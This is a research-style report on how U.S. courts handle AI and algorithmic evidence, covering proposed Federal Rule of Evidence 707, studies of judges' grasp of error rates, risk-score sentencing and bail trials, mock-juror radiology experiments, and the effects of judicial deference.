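The committee's solution was a proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if it would count as expert testimony when given by a person. Law360 (2025) gives the example of a digital analysis of whether two works are similar enough to infringe copyright. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report that a patient uses to show that a doctor missed an illness.

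According to Proskauer, the committee had voted eight to one to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, as its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records.

Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence (FRE) 707 argued that AI output often does the work of an expert and should pass the same test. The American College of Trial Lawyers, in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, says the rule would stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

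Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal:

- **It is too early.** Thomas Allman, who testified at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), called the draft premature. A few others thought there was no problem to solve yet and that the committee should wait to see how AI develops.
- **It is unnecessary.** The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).
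- **It could backfire.** The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), supported the goal but thought the text would encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence.
- **It covers too much.** Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad a term.

Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it. Some wanted to always require an expert, while others thought unbiased tests could show that a system was reliable.

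### The redraft and its future

The committee revised the rule in May 2026 to address several of these objections. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The rule would not apply to facts that courts accept without proof.

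This partly answers the Washington Legal Foundation's objection, because a party could rarely save money by replacing its expert with machine output. The objection that the rule covers too much is harder to answer. The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Idaho's care budget formula or a simple risk score might fit that definition, although anyone with the list of weights could check the result by hand.

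In its notes, the committee suggests that judges consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether someone could reproduce or audit its output. It also suggests asking whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. The committee compares this to the duty of human experts to explain how their experience supports their conclusion. But an expert could overcome the problem by explaining how developers trained the system and showing that it rarely errs. That is close to the approach in *Wakefield*, so an opaque model with good test results could be admissible.

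The committee wants the same basic standard for AI and human experts, plus some precautions for AI. It suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Its reason is that jurors can watch a lawyer cross-examine a human expert but not a machine.

At the same May meeting, the committee decided to consult experts in technology and law about the redraft before seeking public comment. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that members were considering the results of a survey of nearly 1,000 judges about AI. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group, describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed.

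Rule 707 was still a draft at the end of 2026. The U.S. Courts website does not list it among the evidence rules approved for public comment that year. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule passes, federal judges must decide case by case how to handle AI output that no expert presents.

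Ontario may act sooner. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a committee there has drafted civil court rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to release the text in November 2026.

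## How well judges handle technical evidence and algorithmic advice

The draft rule on AI evidence would have federal judges weigh training data, validation tests and error rates. Researchers have studied how well judges handle this kind of technical evidence since the *Daubert* decision made judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. Others have studied what judges do when an algorithm advises them, how jurors treat doctors who used AI, and whether the legal standard a court applies affects who wins. Most of this research involved simpler tools than today's AI.

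### What judges know about error rates

In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state court judges, drawn at random to represent state judges nationally, about the *Daubert* criteria. The response rates were high for such busy people, at 71% for a telephone interview and 81% for a second part.

The judges strongly supported their role as gatekeepers, but few could explain two of the criteria they were supposed to apply. Only 6% clearly understood falsifiability, the principle that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. A majority understood peer review and general acceptance, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2002).

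The survey is 25 years old and did not cover federal judges. The researchers asked judges to explain concepts, not to decide a case, and a judge who cannot define an error rate over the telephone may do better after hearing two experts argue about one. Still, the results suggest that many judges would not notice a problem with an error rate unless a lawyer pointed it out.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2001 survey. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* reports interviews with 41 judges in a state that uses the *Frye* test, which is too few to estimate how common any misunderstanding is. A larger survey covered 164 judges from 39 states who had taken courses at the National Judicial College. Their estimates of forensic error rates fitted the research better than many laypeople's do. This is more encouraging than the 2001 survey, but judges who sign up for courses may know more than their colleagues,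 and forensic methods are more familiar to them than a new AI model. Even these judges said that the articles and courses they relied on were hard to get, according to CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center at Iowa State University.

An article from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, reviewed studies of published opinions from the first years after *Daubert*. Judges seemed to be examining expert evidence more actively, but they still relied more on whether a field accepted a method than on the newer criteria. Published opinions are a small and unusual share of all rulings, so these findings may not apply to unpublished ones.

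O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch, in *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, analyzed 575 federal trial court rulings on contested experts. Judges favored natural scientists and medical experts over social scientists, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences among the experts, judges and cases. The researchers suggest that people who cannot assess a claim rely on the expert's discipline instead. The adjustment cannot rule out that the natural scientists had better evidence.

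These habits could help or hurt an AI tool. Its main advantage over a person is often a measured error rate, which a judge who doesn't understand error rates may give little weight. A judge who asks about general acceptance will tend to reject new tools. But a judge who uses the expert's field as a shortcut for judging reliability may be too easily impressed if a computer scientist presents the tool.

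Such mistakes have both helped and hurt algorithmic evidence. Judge Mattice's confusion about confidence levels favored Tennessee's teacher scores, while Judge Schopf's experiment with Copilot, which tested its consistency but not its accuracy, counted against the tool.

Judges who lack technical knowledge can ask for help, and federal judges may appoint their own neutral expert. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that judges often don't seek help because they overestimate their ability to handle technical matters. Some do acknowledge their limits, as Justice Abrahamson did when she admitted that her court did not understand COMPAS.

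### What judges are now taught about AI

The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine produce the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the main reference work for federal judges on these subjects. The fourth edition, by Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, came out on December 31, 2025, and the Center sends printed copies to the federal judiciary. It was the first update in 15 years, according to Eos, a science news magazine, and it includes new guides to computer science and AI.

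Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, do not try to turn judges into technical experts. They write that judges "need to know good questions to ask", and they propose four sets:

- How is someone using the model, and did its designers intend that use?
- Does the judge or jury understand its strengths, limits and risks, such as bias?
- Is it authentic, relevant and reliable, and does using it comply with the Constitution, statutes and the rules of evidence?
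- Did an algorithm, a person or both make a "judicial decision", and did someone document it well enough for an appeal?

If judges asked these questions consistently, they would scrutinize AI more closely. The guide tells courts to examine each system on its own facts instead of relying on precedent, because the technology changes quickly. It also notes that data sets, like humans, are biased, and that machines can be better than people at some tasks. But none of the four questions is about how well a person would do the same job without the tool. A judge who followed them could reject a model for a flaw that she would tolerate in an official.

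Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2023) had already written a similar but longer guide for the Center, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*. It is too early to tell whether either guide has changed any rulings.

### Risk scores in Virginia

The *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Loomis* predicted that judges would trust risk scores too much and "anchor" on them. Virginia offers a good test because its courts began using a risk score statewide for certain nonviolent felonies in July 2002.

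A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet with facts such as the offender's age, gender, employment and criminal record, and added up the points. The state set a cutoff to pick out the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. If the total fell below it, the sheet that went to the judge had a ticked box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or another alternative to jail, or a shorter jail sentence for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

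Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups posed almost the same risk, but only those below the cutoff were recommended for an alternative punishment. They were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation itself affected sentencing, as the anchoring argument predicts. But judges and prosecutors followed the recommendation in fewer than half the cases where it was made.

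The researchers then compared offenders who qualified for the score with those who did not, before and after its introduction. Overall, the courts sent as many nonviolent offenders to prison and jail as before. They gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no solid evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

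The treatment of young offenders explains part of this result. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people scored high, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After courts began using the score, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by an estimated 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The judges departed from the recommendations partly out of leniency toward the young, which the formula ignored.

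In the courts where the score had the most influence, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences grew after the score was introduced. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient with white defendants who scored high than with black defendants who had the same score. The researchers found no such increase statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate one.

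Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences for rape fell on average. The researchers suggest a political explanation, which they call a hypothesis and did not test directly. Judges told them that releasing someone who then reoffends is far worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have, and a low score may protect the judge from blame. If judges value an algorithm for this protection, they may also sympathize with an official who relied on one, which would support the prediction of less scrutiny.

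The study has other limits. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often help settle the sentence, so the results reflect their choices as well as judges'. The score was also a short checklist whose points any judge could read, so the results may not apply to more complex models. A judge might trust a complex model more or less because she cannot see what it leaves out.

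### The randomized trial in Dane County

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at bail hearings. The PSA uses age and criminal history to estimate whether an arrested person will miss court dates, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these estimates into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying. The commissioner, the judicial officer who decides, may ignore the recommendation.

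*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in which the court numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff gave the commissioner a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only if the case number ended in an even digit. In both groups of cases, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The trial took in cases from mid-2017 until the end of 2019, and the researchers then followed them for two years.

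Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025, analyzed interim data from 1,891 of these cases. Their counts show how often the human decision matched the recommendation:

| | Human without the PSA | Human with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
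| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The commissioner agreed with the score only 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, and still went against it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. This is evidence that judges don't accept a score just because a computer produced it.

The researchers also asked whether the PSA improved the decisions, which is hard to measure. If someone stays in jail because he cannot pay, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. Randomization solves part of this problem. The share of people who would have behaved well if released is unknown, but on average it is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. This lets them measure the difference without knowing either rate.

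The PSA did not significantly change the accuracy of the decisions. Following its recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to a person, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model tested in place of the human also did worse, but models have improved greatly since 2024, so that result is weak evidence about current ones.

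According to The Good Men Project, an online magazine, one judge held all the hearings in the Dane County analysis. That judge may have been unusually independent. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond differently to a score. Such differences can change the effect that a trial like this measures.

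The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that seeing the PSA moved commissioners' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners granted a signature bond to 45% when they saw the PSA and to 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the PSA group were linked to new criminal activity before their cases ended, almost the same as the 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

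Griffin and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to change the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested. If the first reason is right, a commissioner who often ignored the score was giving it about the right weight.

A second trial took place in Utah, where judges made the first release decision using paper files, without a live hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to study how to design algorithmic scores. Utah's setting is closer to a court reviewing a written record, but the judges were still making their own decisions rather than reviewing someone else's.

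### Using advice and reviewing someone else's use of it

The judges in Virginia and Dane County were free to replace the score with their own opinion. When a judge reviews Idaho's care budgets or EPA's cancer estimate, someone else has already relied on the tool, lawyers have pointed out its faults, and the law often forbids the judge to substitute her own view. So a judge who ignores a risk score at a bail hearing might still uphold an official who followed one.

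Researchers could easily test directly whether judges review AI-assisted decisions differently. They could give a large group of judges the same decision with the same reasons, tell half of them that software had helped produce it, and compare how many in each half upheld it. Neither the Virginia study nor the Dane County trial did this. The closest comparison comes from experiments in which ordinary people play jurors and judge the same medical mistake with and without AI.

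### How mock jurors judge radiologists who used AI

In the first experiment, published in 2025, researchers gave more than 1,300 people two invented malpractice cases. A radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and lung cancer in the other. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed.

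Participants were harshest when the AI had been right and the radiologist wrong. In that version, 72.9% sided against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, says this could be worse for radiologists than missing something "with no AI in the first place". Participants blamed radiologists less when the AI had made the same mistake.

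AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants also judged a radiologist who had overruled the AI less harshly when they were told how often the AI was wrong. Presumably they realized that an AI raises many false alarms and that a careful doctor has to dismiss some of them.

The follow-up experiment used only the brain bleed case. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes 282 participants who read about a 50-year-old patient. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, one group read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The other group read that the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the radiologist wrongly called the scan normal. Almost 75% of the first group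 thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of the second.

The follow-up, by researchers at Brown University, Penn State and Seton Hall University's law school, suggests that people care whether a professional reached an independent view before consulting the machine. Judge Brown reasoned similarly when he let Mark Lehnert testify about the splitting maul, because Lehnert had written his report before he asked ChatGPT. Both the study and the ruling support the prediction that scrutiny depends on how people use a tool.

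Participants in these experiments punished radiologists for ignoring AI when it was right, so the results do not show that people distrust AI. If judges reacted the same way, an official who overruled an accurate model could face closer scrutiny than one who never had a model. Cautious officials would then learn to agree with the software, which would undermine any requirement that a person check its output.

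The results may not apply to judges. The participants read short summaries and heard from no lawyers or opposing experts. They knew that the scan showed an abnormality, whereas a judge reviewing a pollution forecast or a parole decision often cannot know the right answer. They also had to decide whether a doctor had been careless, which is not a question courts ask when reviewing agencies.

### Whether the standard of review changes who wins

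Much of the debate about AI in administrative law is about which standard courts should apply, on the assumption that the standard affects the result. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, tested that assumption for disputes over what a statute means. He searched about 500,000 published Supreme Court and federal appeals court cases for those in which an agency had interpreted a statute.

Legal experts read a sample of cases and marked whether the court had accepted the agency's interpretation. Stiglitz then had a language model summarize each case and trained a smaller model to predict the experts' labels from the summaries. This method scored 0.84 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

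Agencies won about 58% of these cases in the appeals courts between 1920 and 2020, and 50% in the Supreme Court. If deference mattered a great deal, agencies should have won more often after courts became more deferential, in 1937 and again after *Chevron* in 1984. Instead, their success rate stayed close to 60% in the appeals courts and declined in the Supreme Court.

Many other things changed over those years, so Stiglitz narrowed the comparison to 5 to 40 years on each side of a change, and in some versions compared the same judges before and after. For *Chevron*, he treated any change of less than about 5 percentage points as too small to matter, because an agency's chances differ by roughly that much between two appeals courts picked at random. All but one of his estimates for the appeals courts fell within that range.

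The most serious objection is that agencies may have changed their behavior. An agency told that courts will defer may adopt a bolder interpretation, which courts will reject more often. Stiglitz built a model to see how far this could hide the effect. In it, an agency chooses how bold its interpretation will be, from 0 (cautious) to 1 (bold), and each judge has a limit on the same scale. The agency wants the boldest interpretation that courts are likely to uphold.

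Suppose the judges' limits are evenly spread along the scale. Without deference, the agency's best choice is 0.5, and it wins half its cases. Now suppose that deference makes every judge accept interpretations up to 0.2 beyond her own limit. If the agency stayed at 0.5, it would win 70% of the time. Its best choice, however, is 0.6, where it wins 60%. Deference therefore raises its win rate by 10 percentage points instead of 20, because the agency also chooses a bolder interpretation. A large effect of deference should still be visible in the data, though it will look smaller than it is.

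Stiglitz admits that he cannot measure how bold the interpretations were. Challengers may also have stopped suing in cases they now expected to lose, which could also hide an effect. His strongest evidence against these explanations is that agencies did no better even in the first years after *Chevron*, before they had much time to adapt.

An earlier study he cites, by Barnett and Walker, appears to show otherwise. Agencies won about 20 percentage points more often when an appeals court applied *Chevron* than when it applied *Skidmore*, a less deferential standard that gives the agency's view only as much weight as the court finds persuasive. But judges often had some choice of standard. A judge who already agreed with the agency may have been more likely to choose *Chevron*, in which case the standard did not cause the win.

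Stiglitz thinks judges' time and resources explain more about how they review agencies' work than legal doctrine does. A judge is a generalist with one to four law clerks, most of them recent graduates. She cannot redo an agency's work in every case, so she usually accepts it, whatever the official standard. When she cares strongly about the result, she can usually find a legal route to it. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion in *Chevron*, which a legal historian reads as relief that he could stop thinking about the case.

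Stiglitz studied disputes about law, where judges are most comfortable, not disputes about facts or forecasts. His results therefore do not show whether the extra deference courts give to scientific predictions changes who wins. But his explanation should apply more strongly to those predictions, because checking a model takes more time and technical help than reading a statute. If he is right, busy judges will tend to accept an agency's AI-assisted forecast unless challengers can point to an easily understood error. A stricter legal standard for AI might then change few results unless courts also got more clerks or neutral experts to help apply it.
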